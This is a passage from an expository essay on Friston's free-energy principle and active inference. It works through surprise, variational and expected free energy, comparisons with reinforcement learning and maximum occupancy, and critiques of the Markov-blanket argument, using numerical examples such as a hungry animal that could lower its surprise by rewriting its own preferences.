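# Active inference, the free-energy principle, and agents that rewrite their own predictive models

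## Surprise, prediction and the generative model

The free-energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, is a theory about systems that maintain themselves, especially living things. According to the principle, anything that persists can be described as keeping its sensations unsurprising under some model of what causes them. Active inference applies the same idea to the mind: an animal perceives by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses, and acts to make what it senses fit its beliefs. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call the principle both influential and controversial, and think its difficult mathematics has hindered productive debate. The core of that mathematics, though, takes only a few lines of probability theory.

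Suppose an animal expects food at dusk but none comes. Its sensations are now improbable under its own model, so its surprise is high. It can reduce that surprise by hunting successfully, which makes its sensations match the model again, or by ceasing to expect food, so that the model predicts an empty stomach. An animal that regularly did the second would starve. The theory therefore has to explain what rules out the second option, and what happens to an agent that can take it.

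### The model that defines surprise

An agent receives observations, written o, but has no direct access to the hidden states, written s, that cause them. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of warmth, where the sensation is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the two, p(o,s). It factors into a prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state before the observation arrives, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation given each hidden state. The model can be used to predict observations from hidden states and to infer the posterior p(s|o), the probability of each hidden state given the observation. In this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution over hidden states and does not imply a conscious opinion.

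Adding up p(o,s) over every hidden state gives the model evidence, p(o|m): the probability that the model m gives to the observation, averaged over all the causes it might have had. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that number:

surprise = −ln p(o|m)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.693, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.6. High evidence is therefore the same as low surprise. Da Costa and colleagues point out that this quantity is different from the feeling of surprise. For example, a dangerously low body temperature is a surprising state for a sleeping person, even though the person doesn't notice it.

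To survive, a living body must stay within a narrow range of temperatures, blood chemistries and so on, so the distribution of its states has low entropy. Entropy is average surprise. According to *What is value*, a 2012 paper on reward and evidence, the long-run average of an agent's surprise equals the entropy of its sensory states under ergodic assumptions, which let an average over time stand in for an average over the distribution. So an agent that keeps surprise low from moment to moment also keeps itself within its usual range.

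### Variational free energy

An agent can rarely compute surprise directly, because the evidence is a sum over every possible combination of hidden causes. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who would need the probability of a citrus aroma under every combination of grape, region and winemaking technique. Thirty causes that are each either present or absent make more than a billion combinations. Tasters still recognise the aroma quickly, so presumably they are not computing that sum.

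The proposal is that they approximate. The agent holds a belief q(s), a distribution over hidden states that need not be the right one, and improves it. Improvement needs a yardstick. The KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL[q‖p] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The aim is to shrink the divergence between q(s) and the exact posterior p(s|o), but the agent cannot compute the exact posterior either, since Bayes' rule has the evidence in its denominator. What it can compute is the variational free energy:

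F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q means an average weighted by the agent's current belief. The agent has access to both terms inside the bracket, one from its belief and the other from its generative model.

There are two useful ways to rearrange F, which come from the two ways of factoring the joint probability. Since p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o), omitting m to save space,

F = KL[q(s)‖p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

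which is divergence plus surprise. A divergence is never negative, so F is never less than surprise, and the two are equal exactly when the belief equals the posterior. Minimising F by changing the belief is therefore a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Taking p(o,s) = p(o|s) p(s) instead,

F = KL[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

which is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the log probability of the observation, averaged over the belief. Da Costa and colleagues compare this reading to Occam's principle: a good explanation fits the data while moving the prior as little as it can.

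The hungry animal now detects a smell. Food is either present or absent, and the prior for each is 0.5. The smell has a probability of 0.8 if food is present and 0.2 if it is absent. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise of the smell is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for food is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8.

Before the animal has updated, its belief in food is still 0.5, and

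F = 0.5 (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) + 0.5 (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) = 0.916 nats

Free energy F initially exceeds surprise by 0.223 nats, the divergence between the old belief and the posterior. This gap shrinks as belief in food rises, reaching zero at a belief of 0.8, where F equals the surprise of 0.693 nats.

| Belief that food is present | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
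| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

An animal that becomes certain because of the smell, as in the last row, has the highest accuracy of the three. But it has exactly the same F as an animal that ignores the smell, because the increase in complexity cancels the gain in accuracy.

Surprise stays at 0.693 in every row because it depends only on the observation and the model, not on beliefs about the food. Perception lowers F, the upper bound on surprise, and can make it equal to surprise in a problem with two states, but usually not in larger ones. To keep the calculation manageable, Da Costa and colleagues restrict q to a simple family in which the hidden states at successive moments are independent once the agent's course of action is fixed. If the exact posterior lies outside that family, the lowest available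 F is still somewhat above surprise.

Variational free energy is easily confused with the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, which is a system's internal energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Helmholtz free energy is measured in joules and limits how much work the system can do at constant temperature. Variational free energy has the same algebraic form, an average energy minus an entropy, if −ln p(o,s) is treated as an energy. This resemblance comes from physics. *What is value* credits the bound to the physicist Richard Feynman and, in machine learning, to Hinton and van Camp. But variational free energy is measured in nats, so when the animal's F falls by 0.223 nats, the animal has learned something about food but has not gained any physical energy.

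### From unconscious inference to the free-energy principle

Hermann von Helmholtz introduced two ideas behind the theory, free energy in thermodynamics and perception as inference in psychology. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, he never connected them. His argument about perception began in optics. He thought retinal signals could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see objects in depth that keep their size and colour as the light and the distance change. As *Predictions not commands* reconstructs his argument, he concluded that the brain must work out the causes of a retinal image from the image itself, a process he called unconscious inference.

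Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, traces the idea through Donald MacKay's automata of 1956, which perceive by comparing expected with actual input, and Ulric Neisser's "analysis-by-synthesis" of 1967, to David Mumford's 1992 suggestion that the hierarchy of the cortex works this way. Predictive coding, which supplied a mechanism, began as a method for compressing signals by transmitting only what the receiver could not have predicted. In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of visual cortex, higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back the prediction error, which the higher areas use to correct their estimates. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) presents Friston's framework as an extension of that model. Each prediction error is weighted by its precision, which is the inverse variance of the signal, or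 the confidence due to it, so what an animal sees at noon should change its beliefs more than what it sees at dusk.

The theory took free energy from machine learning. In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-workers described the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns to infer the causes of its input without labelled examples. It combined Helmholtz's ideas of free energy and perception as inference for the first time. Friston applied this combination to the cortex in a 2005 paper. In his account, perception minimises free energy for the current stimulus, learning minimises its average over all the stimuli the brain encounters, and the electrical response to a stimulus is a brief expression of prediction error.

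Action came into the theory a year later. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, argued that a system can minimise free energy by changing how it samples its surroundings as well as by changing what it represents. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, then solved the mountain-car problem without using reward. In this standard test, an underpowered car has to climb a steep hill. By 2010 Friston was proposing the principle as a possible unified theory of the brain. In a later phase, which Millidge and colleagues date from 2013, the argument shifted to the physics of random dynamical systems and began to use the Markov blanket, the set of states that separates a system from its surroundings.

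"Predictive processing", "active inference" and "the free-energy principle" name different ideas, and people often cause confusion by treating them as one theory. Predictive processing is the broad hypothesis that brains work by predicting their input and correcting the errors; predictive coding is a specific scheme for doing so. Active inference explains perception, learning and action as free-energy minimisation under a generative model. For planning, it also needs expected free energy to rank possible courses of action. The free-energy principle is more general than either and need not mention brains. Da Costa and colleagues treat the principle as a consequence of basic assumptions about living systems, and the process theory as a hypothesis about the computations that carry it out. Recordings from neurons can count against a process theory, but it is much less clear that they could count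 against the principle.

### Four things that can change

Friston and Stephan (2007), in *Free-energy and the brain*, say that a system can minimise free energy by changing how it samples the environment or by changing its expectations. By changing expectations they mean perception, but an animal that gives up on food has also changed its expectations, and giving up is very different from recognising a smell. A finer division into four categories separates these cases.

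1. Beliefs about hidden states can change, which is perception. Belief in food goes from 0.5 to 0.8, and F comes down to meet a surprise that has not moved.
2. The model's parameters can change. If food turns out to be present nine evenings in ten, the animal's prior for food drifts from 0.5 towards 0.9. At 0.9 the evidence for the same smell is 0.74, and its surprise is 0.301 nats.
3. The world can change, because the animal acts on it. Beliefs and model stay as they were, and a different observation arrives.
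4. The model's structure or its preferences can change. A change of structure, the business of structure learning, adds or removes variables, values or connections: the animal might come to allow for a third possibility, that the smell comes from bait in a trap. A change of preferences alters which outcomes the animal seeks.

Da Costa and colleagues order most of these by speed, with perception the fastest, parameter learning slower and structure learning the slowest. *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* also lists four: perception, action, attention and model selection. Attention there means adjusting expected precisions, which would fall under parameters in the list above, and model selection means simplifying internal models. The paper has no separate entry for preferences.

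Active inference uses probabilities to represent both what an agent predicts and what it wants, whereas most theories of choice represent wants separately, with a utility or reward function. The prior preferences are the part of the generative model that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as building in an "optimism bias". For example, an animal that wants to eat has a model in which it will probably eat, and it acts to make that prediction come true.

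Suppose that the hungry animal's model gives probability 0.95 to a meal by nightfall and 0.05 to none. Going without then has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, while a successful hunt has a surprise of −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats. If the two probabilities were swapped instead, going without would also have a surprise of 0.05 nats, but the animal would still be hungry.

How surprising hunger is therefore depends on the model used to evaluate it. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* explains that the m in −ln p(o|m) stands for this model. Many formulas omit m, usually without harm, because the kind of creature determines which model applies. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* says that an agent does not have to learn its surprise "because it defines the agent". A fish, for example, makes water probable and dry land improbable just by being a fish.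 This works as long as the agent stays the same kind of agent. Once it can alter m, the 3.0 nats before the change and the 0.05 after it come from different models, so the drop does not show that anything has improved for the animal. Statisticians do compare models by how probable each makes the same data, which is sensible for hypotheses about where food is. But if preferences are compared this way on a night without food, the best-scoring model belongs to an animal that has stopped wanting to eat.

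## How active inference explains action

An animal that keeps expecting a meal has to act until the meal arrives. Active inference explains this in two parts. The first is movement, in which a prediction about the body causes the movement it describes. The second is planning, in which the agent compares courses of action before starting any of them. Most of the mathematics and most of the dispute are about planning.

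### From a prediction to a movement

Suppose someone's forearm is lying on a table and they want to raise it by 30 degrees. On the traditional account, the brain calculates which muscle commands would produce the movement and sends them down the spinal cord. *Predictions not commands* replaces these commands with predictions.

To raise an arm from a table, the brain first predicts what the arm would feel like if it were already up. Most of these predictions concern proprioception, the sense of position that comes from receptors in the muscles and joints. Because the arm is still on the table, the signals from these receptors don't match the predictions, which produces a prediction error. The brain can reduce this error by correcting its belief about where the arm is, as in ordinary perception, or by moving the arm.

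Which of these happens depends on precision. In the simplest case, the brain's estimate of the angle is an average of the predicted angle (30 degrees) and the sensed angle (0 degrees), each weighted by its precision. If the sensory signal has four times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is (1 × 30 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 6 degrees, which leaves very little error to drive a movement. If the sensory signal has only a quarter of the prediction's precision, the estimate is (4 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 24 degrees, which leaves a much larger error. So to move the arm, the brain has to lower the precision of the sensory evidence that the arm is still. Without this sensory attenuation, a person would be unable to lift their arm, even though they could sense its position accurately.

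Reflexes then cancel the error. When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, receptors in it fire, and motor neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract. In active inference, the descending prediction sets the muscle length that this kind of reflex maintains, much as a dial sets the temperature that a thermostat maintains. The arm rises until its sensed position matches the predicted one. The attenuation therefore has to be selective, weakening the error's influence on belief while still letting the reflex respond to it.

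The evidence in *Predictions not commands* is mostly anatomical. The pathways that descend from motor cortex begin in the deep layers and spread widely, as do the backward connections of visual cortex, which carry predictions in predictive coding. This similarity is suggestive but indirect evidence, because similar wiring could carry different signals. A command that specified a target position would also be hard to distinguish from a prediction of that position. Under active inference, the brain no longer has to work out the muscle forces needed to reach for a cup, but it still has the difficult task of finding the joint angles that would put the hand on the cup.

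A movement like this reduces variational free energy in the present moment. That is not enough for an animal deciding whether to read a signpost before it sets off, because the observations relevant to that decision haven't happened yet.

### Scoring a policy

For longer-range choices, the agent considers a set of policies, or sequences of actions, and proceeds as follows.

1. For each policy π, it uses its generative model to predict the hidden states that would follow, Q(s|π), and the outcomes it would observe, Q(o|π).
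2. It gives the policy a score, the expected free energy G(π). Lower is better.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′)), where the sum runs over all the policies and γ is a precision. A high γ makes the agent almost always choose the lowest score, while a low γ makes it choose more randomly.
4. It takes the first action, observes the result, updates its beliefs and plans again.

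Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give the score in two forms. For a single step, and leaving aside what the agent might learn about its model's parameters, these are

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π)‖P(o|c)] + E_Q[−ln P(o|s)]

G(π) = E_Q[−ln P(o|c)] − E_Q[KL[Q(s|o,π)‖Q(s|π)]]

Expected free energy can be written in two equivalent forms. The first is risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how far the outcomes the agent predicts diverge from those it prefers, and ambiguity is how unpredictable outcomes would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. The second form is expected surprise minus expected information gain. Surprise is how improbable an outcome is under the agent's preferences, and information gain is how far the agent expects the outcome to move its beliefs about hidden states. The two forms are equal because expected information gain is the entropy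 of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity, so an outcome is informative to the extent that it varies with the hidden state rather than by chance.

Prior preferences enter only through P(o|c), where c stands for the parameters that encode them. The agent's forecasts come from the rest of the model. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. Friston and colleagues also include information gain about parameters, and in this paper they add a term for the structure of the model.

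### A worked example

An animal knows that food is either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. It can go left, go right, read a reliable sign, or wait. Its preferences assign probabilities to five possible outcomes: 0.5 to being fed, 0.02 to going unfed, and 0.16 each to reading "left" on the sign, reading "right" on the sign, and observing nothing. The penalty for each outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 0.69 nats for being fed, 3.91 for going unfed, and 1.83 for each of the others.

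| Action | Predicted outcome | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sign | sign-left or sign-right, 0.5 each | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Guess left | fed or unfed, 0.5 each | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Wait | nothing | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Go left, knowing the food is there | fed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Reading the sign has the lowest score of the options at the start, so the agent reads it first. If the sign points left, going left scores 0.69 and the agent goes left. Guessing left would also have revealed where the food was, so it has the same information gain as reading the sign, but the agent would have risked going hungry.

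Ambiguity is zero in every row because the location of the food determines the outcome. If the sign were right only 80% of the time, reading it would have an ambiguity of 0.50 nats. Its score would rise to 1.64, slightly worse than guessing, so the agent would no longer read the sign.

The agent reliably reads first only if the precision, γ, is fairly high. With γ = 1, the softmax gives reading a probability of 0.36 and each of the two guesses 0.23, so the agent is more likely to guess than to read. With γ = 10, it reads 98% of the time.

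If two of the preferences are swapped, so that fed has probability 0.02 and unfed 0.5, the first three scores don't change. The agent still reads the sign, but if the sign points left, the agent goes right, using the same knowledge just as efficiently to avoid eating. Nothing in the calculation penalizes an animal for having these preferences, which is one reason the theory usually holds preferences fixed.

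### Does the score follow from free energy?

Expected free energy sounds like the average free energy an agent will have in the future, and the usual argument for it relies on that interpretation. An agent minimises free energy, so the only consistent belief it can have about its policies is that they will keep minimising it. Future observations are uncertain, so the agent has to use an expectation.

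Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reject the identification. They carry the definition of variational free energy into the future as directly as they can, and get a different quantity, the free energy of the future (FEF):

FEF(π) = E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E_Q[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

The expected free energy (G) and the free energy of the future (FEF) both use P̃, the generative model with the agent's preferences built in. They differ only in that FEF contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, while G contains the belief it would hold before. This difference equals the expected information gain, so G = FEF − expected information gain. Because an active inference agent minimizes G, its curiosity is, as Millidge and colleagues put it, "present by construction".

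In the food example, if the agent's inference is exact, FEF equals the expected cost, which is 1.83 for reading the sign, 1.83 for waiting and 2.30 for guessing. An agent that minimised FEF one step at a time would therefore have no reason to read the sign rather than wait. The sign's advantage comes entirely from the 0.69 nats of information gain that G subtracts. This subtraction also removes the property that made variational free energy useful. FEF is an upper bound on the surprise the agent expects under its preferences, so lowering FEF lowers the limit on that surprise. G normally lies below that surprise, and lowering G through more information gain widens the gap.

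Millidge and colleagues don't think this rules out using G, but they propose an alternative with a clearer origin, the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, taken over states and outcomes together. It keeps the same information gain and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives. But it leaves out the penalty for ambiguity, which can produce odd results. In the food example, a perfect sign, a sign that was right 80% of the time and a sign that pointed left or right at random would all score 1.14.

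Defenders of G have tried to justify it in two other ways, one of them based on physics. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) uses expected free energy to specify the most likely path of a system's internal and active states. In this formulation, the complexity and accuracy terms of variational free energy become risk and ambiguity. Friston and colleagues also trace G to this argument. This justification depends on the physical assumptions and on whether animals satisfy them.

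The other route stays within inference. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the agent two extra "epistemic" priors, one favouring policies that leave many future states open and the other favouring states that produce informative observations. Minimising ordinary variational free energy under this enlarged model then gives a softmax over policies that contains G, along with a term for departing from past experience and a term for habit. The algebra is correct, but the agent's curiosity comes from the added priors. De Vries argues for them on the grounds that in a large agent made of many smaller ones, fast fluctuations average out, so the remaining uncertainty is about the environment and it makes sense to resolve it. That may well be true of some agents, but it is an extra premise.

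Researchers also disagree about which G needs deriving. The four formulations in the literature aren't always interchangeable; de Vries, for example, measures risk over hidden states rather than outcomes. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) looks for a single definition that yields all four. One candidate does, but it has no known justification, and it restricts what an agent can prefer because preferences over outcomes have to be reachable through the likelihood. If a sign is right 80% of the time whichever side the food is on, no distribution over the two sides can make "sign-left" 90% probable. A second candidate has a justification but yields only two of the formulations. The later version of the paper discusses a proposed unification based on the free-energy principle, which applies to systems without random fluctuations.

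So expected free energy looks like a reasonable objective for an agent that has to find things out, but minimising free energy doesn't require the agent to adopt it. An argument that an animal must be curious because it must minimise surprise needs one of these extra assumptions.

### Wanting and believing

Finding the cupboard empty should change a person's belief that it contains food, but not their desire for food. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world fits them. Active inference uses probability distributions for both, so one could object that it confuses them or leaves out desire altogether.

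Colin Klein argues in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that purely predictive models have serious trouble accounting for motivation. In *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press object that theories on which brains only reduce the mismatch between expectation and reality leave key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reply in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022). They separate the theory of movement from the theory of decisions and say only the second needs desires. They argue that the formalism for decisions has terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly, though none is called "desire".

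The food example supports them on the formal point. The animal's forecasts are in Q(o|π) and its desires are in P(o|c), so it can be certain that it won't eat while strongly preferring to. It desires to be fed, and the strength of that desire is the difference of 3.22 nats between the log-probabilities of "fed" and "unfed" under P(o|c). Keeping forecasts and desires separate matters a great deal. If the animal's preferences influenced its forecast, it might expect to find food on the left with probability 0.96, the share that "fed" has of its preferences for "fed" and "unfed". Guessing left would then score 0.65, and the animal would guess without reading the sign and be wrong half the time.

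Millidge and colleagues see the same danger, since an agent whose only model was biased towards its goals would presumably make biased inferences. They therefore give the agent an unbiased model for prediction and a biased copy for evaluating policies. They add that the standard scheme seems to need two models anyway, and that it is unclear what this means for the claim that an agent has a single generative model.

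Movement is a harder case. The brain's prediction that the arm is at 30 degrees is false at first, and the arm rises only because the brain discounts the evidence against that prediction. Here a single quantity serves as both a belief and an intention. Smith and colleagues can reply that reflexes don't need desires, which seems right for a knee-jerk but a little less so for a deliberate reach.

Neither the theory of movement nor the theory of decisions explains why the animal wants food, or why learning revises its other priors but not this preference.

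### Is this just reward maximisation?

Reinforcement learning, the main rival framework, trains an agent to maximise the total of a numerical reward. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) convert utilities into preferences. If U(o) is the utility of an outcome, the corresponding preferences are a softmax of U, so the penalty −ln P(o|c) is −U(o) plus a constant. They concede that the distinction between the frameworks is in one sense false, since a reward function can serve as a log preference and vice versa. They think the frameworks still differ because reward comes from the environment in reinforcement learning but is a feature of the creature in active inference, and because active inference matches a distribution rather than maximising a total.

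Matching preferred probabilities can change an animal's choice, but only in some circumstances. An animal might have to choose between a certain meal, which scores 0.69 (lower is better), and a gamble whose five outcomes have exactly the probabilities the animal prefers. The gamble has zero risk, so its score equals its ambiguity. If pure chance decides the outcome, the ambiguity is 1.30 nats and the animal takes the meal, as a reward maximiser would. If the outcome instead reveals a hidden state that decided it, the ambiguity is zero and the animal chooses the gamble.

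Information gain is the more familiar difference between active inference and reward maximisation, but it is easy to exaggerate. A reward maximiser that tracks its own uncertainty and looks two moves ahead would also read the sign in the food example, because reading it helps the agent get the food. Reading and then going to the food has an expected loss of 1.83 + 0.69 = 2.53, compared with 3.00 for guessing first and then going to the right place, even if the food is still there. The two agents behave differently if the sign instead shows the result of a coin toss unrelated to food, with the same preferences for its two readings. The active inference agent, scoring one step at a time, still gives the sign 1.14 and reads it, while the reward maximiser ignores it. Whether this curiosity is an advantage depends on how often apparently useless facts turn out to be useful.

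Sajid and colleagues ran a comparison on a modified FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent has to find its way across a small grid. They used an active inference agent, a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action in each state, and a Bayesian reinforcement learner that builds a model of its surroundings. All three did well when the environment stayed the same. When the experimenters took away the reward, the active inference agent explored to improve its model and the Q-learner did not, but the Bayesian learner behaved much like the active inference agent. It seems the important thing was having a model and being uncertain about it, rather than minimising expected free energy in particular. (The active inference agent could also learn preferences of its own.)

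Friston and colleagues distinguish active inference more sharply from reinforcement learning. They argue that information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so no fixed function of states can capture it, and "one cannot learn to be curious". This holds if "state" means the state of the world, but reinforcement learners can treat beliefs as part of the state, which removes much of the contrast. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) do this for active inference itself. They rewrite expected free energy as a Bellman equation, the recursive formula central to reinforcement learning, and compute its value in advance for every combination of position, energy and belief. Their agent knows how its world works and is uncertain only about where food currently is, so the method doesn't yet cover an agent that is still learning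 its model.

De Vries accepts that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty and exploration, but objects that engineers have to add these abilities as extra components and design the reward by hand. Active inference is tidier because it has a single objective, but somebody still has to specify the preferences. He reports no benchmark comparisons.

### An agent without preferences

An agent might not need preferences over outcomes. Under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), it tries to keep open the greatest possible variety of future actions and states. It avoids death without preferring life, because death would leave it with only one possible action.

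Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the two in September 2026, on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, finding food at a source restores 15 units up to a maximum of 30, and an agent with no energy left dies. The sources empty and refill at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The active inference agent's preferences rated every combination of position and energy equally, except those with no energy left, which were rated as bad.

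At high precision, the active inference agent stayed near one of the two food sources. The MOP agent moved between them, wandering when it had plenty of energy and heading more directly for food when it had 15 units or less. Lowering the active inference agent's precision made it range more widely but die sooner. At a precision of 0.8, the two agents' choices were about equally random and they survived for similar lengths of time, but the MOP agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per 1,000 steps, while the active inference agent made 3.8. The active inference agent did not reach the MOP agent's rate at any precision the experimenters tried.

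This is a real difference in behaviour, but the grid probably exaggerates it. Away from the food, both of the agent's observations are coin flips, giving 1.39 nats of ambiguity at every step. At a food source, one observation becomes reliable and the ambiguity falls to 0.69 nats. The agent's objective therefore favours standing on a food source even if the food itself is ignored. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote themselves expect an active inference agent to explore more when many places contain something uncertain to investigate. The test also used their own reformulation of expected free energy, and Moreno-Bote helped develop MOP. A result from one small grid, with preferences that gave the agent no reason to travel, can't settle which principle better describes animals.

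Active inference and MOP may be more alike than the agents' trips suggest. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats both as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote summarise his argument, the main difference is that active inference includes an explicit requirement to stay alive, whereas MOP only implies one. In the grid, the MOP agent has no preference against running out of energy, but the experimenters set a rule that an agent without energy can never move again. If the agent could keep moving without energy, it would have no reason to look for food.

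## The free-energy principle and the question of whose model it is

The generative model of an agent in a simulated grid is written in code, so anyone can read the agent's preferences in the file. Nobody wrote such a file for a mouse, but according to the free-energy principle, a mouse behaves as though it had a generative model simply because it keeps its form. Some readings of the principle hold that the mouse actually has one. The difference matters for an agent that rewrites its model, because a mouse can hardly rewrite a model that exists only in a biologist's description of the mouse.

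### From keeping one's form to holding beliefs

The argument has four steps, which Millidge and colleagues set out along with what each takes for granted.

The argument starts with a system that has a steady state. Over a long enough period, the system spends a predictable share of its time in each possible state, and those shares do not drift. A mouse's body temperature might average 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Millidge and colleagues compare this distribution to a phenotype. Staying in this steady state uses energy, unlike the equilibrium of a dead body, but nonliving systems can do it too, such as the convection cells that form in a heated liquid. The argument assumes the steady state rather than deriving it, so it describes how persisting things behave without explaining why anything persists. No animal strictly has a steady state, because animals grow, age and die, though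 it may be a fair approximation over a few weeks of adult life.

The second step separates the system from its surroundings. Its variables divide into external states η, internal states μ and blanket states b. The blanket states are either sensory, in which case the internal states don't influence them, or active, in which case the external states don't. Together they form a Markov blanket if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

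Someone who knows the state of the blanket then learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. In a cell, the natural candidate for the blanket is the membrane. Once you know the exact state of the membrane, the sugar level outside should carry no further information about the enzymes inside. This step assumes that the system divides up in this way, and that parts with no direct influence on each other are also statistically independent.

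The next step is to treat internal states as beliefs. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a distribution over external states. Suppose that when sugar occupies half the receptors in the membrane, the enzyme level inside averages 20 units and the sugar level outside is 5 units, give or take 1. An average enzyme level of 20 can then serve as a label for "5, give or take 1". If this works for every state of the blanket, one can treat the inside of the cell as holding an estimate of the outside. It fails if the same average enzyme level goes with two quite different distributions of sugar. Calling the label a belief is an interpretation that no one has proved.

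The last step is that the system descends its own surprise. Suppose the mouse's temperature returns towards 37 °C at 0.5 °C an hour for every degree that it is off, while random fluctuations of strength Γ = 0.02 push it up and down. These numbers produce the standard deviation of 0.2 °C. At 38 °C, surprise is 12.5 nats above its minimum and rises by 25 nats per degree. Multiplying that slope by Γ gives 0.5 °C an hour, which is exactly how fast the mouse cools. With many variables, and under suitable conditions, the average motion f of the system is

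f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

The part with Γ reduces surprise. The part with Q, the solenoidal flow, circulates at a constant level of surprise, as a marble might circle the inside of a bowl without rising or falling. This step requires fluctuations that have no memory and limits on which variables the circulating flow connects. The free-energy lemma states that if the beliefs that the internal states encode are close enough to the true posterior, a flow that reduces surprise also reduces variational free energy, and the system looks as if it is doing approximate Bayesian inference.

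### The counterexample and the reply

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, criticized the version of the argument that Friston published in 2013. They found that the absence of direct influence between variables does not imply statistical independence, and that independence does not imply the absence of direct influence. One of their counterexamples has one internal variable, one external variable and two blanket variables, with no direct influence between the internal and external variables. Yet when both blanket variables are held fixed, their figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between inside and outside. This happens because both sides are still responding to the blanket's state a moment ago, which can't be fully recovered from its present state.

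The lemma can fail even in systems that have both properties. In the 2013 version, the encoded belief depends only on the internal states. But in an animal that affects its surroundings, the correct belief about the outside, the posterior, also depends on what the animal is doing. If the active states change slightly while the internal states stay the same, the posterior changes but the encoded belief doesn't, so the divergence between them changes, which the lemma doesn't allow. Biehl and colleagues give explicit systems in which no suitable belief exists. They also show that a suitable belief, where one exists, can be arbitrarily far from the posterior, since a divergence can be constant at any value.

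Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) answered an earlier draft of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, writing that of its observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They restrict the principle to systems in which the independence and the missing influences occur together, and admit that early formulations had not made this explicit. In the general form they give, the restriction rules out any circulating flow between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other.

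They also argue that the size of the divergence does not matter if it is constant. A free energy that is 5 nats above surprise everywhere has the same slopes as one that is 0.1 nats above it everywhere, so the system moves in the same way. They concede that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. They therefore claim only that one can always read a system at steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", which is weaker than claiming that it minimises free energy.

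The biggest change is that Friston and colleagues now attach beliefs to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, rather than to the internal state at a particular moment. The inference therefore appears only on average. They compare this to averaging many recordings of a brain to find its typical response to a stimulus.

Biehl and colleagues accept that this version escapes their counterexample, but call it a different proposal. The average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it can't carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and it is unclear why anyone should attribute the belief to the inside. This may not matter much for a cell, but it seems a serious loss for a mouse. Two mice with the same sensations and posture could disagree about whether a cat is behind the sofa, because only one of them saw it go there. If the belief depends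 only on the present state of the blanket, both mice must have the same belief.

### How many systems qualify

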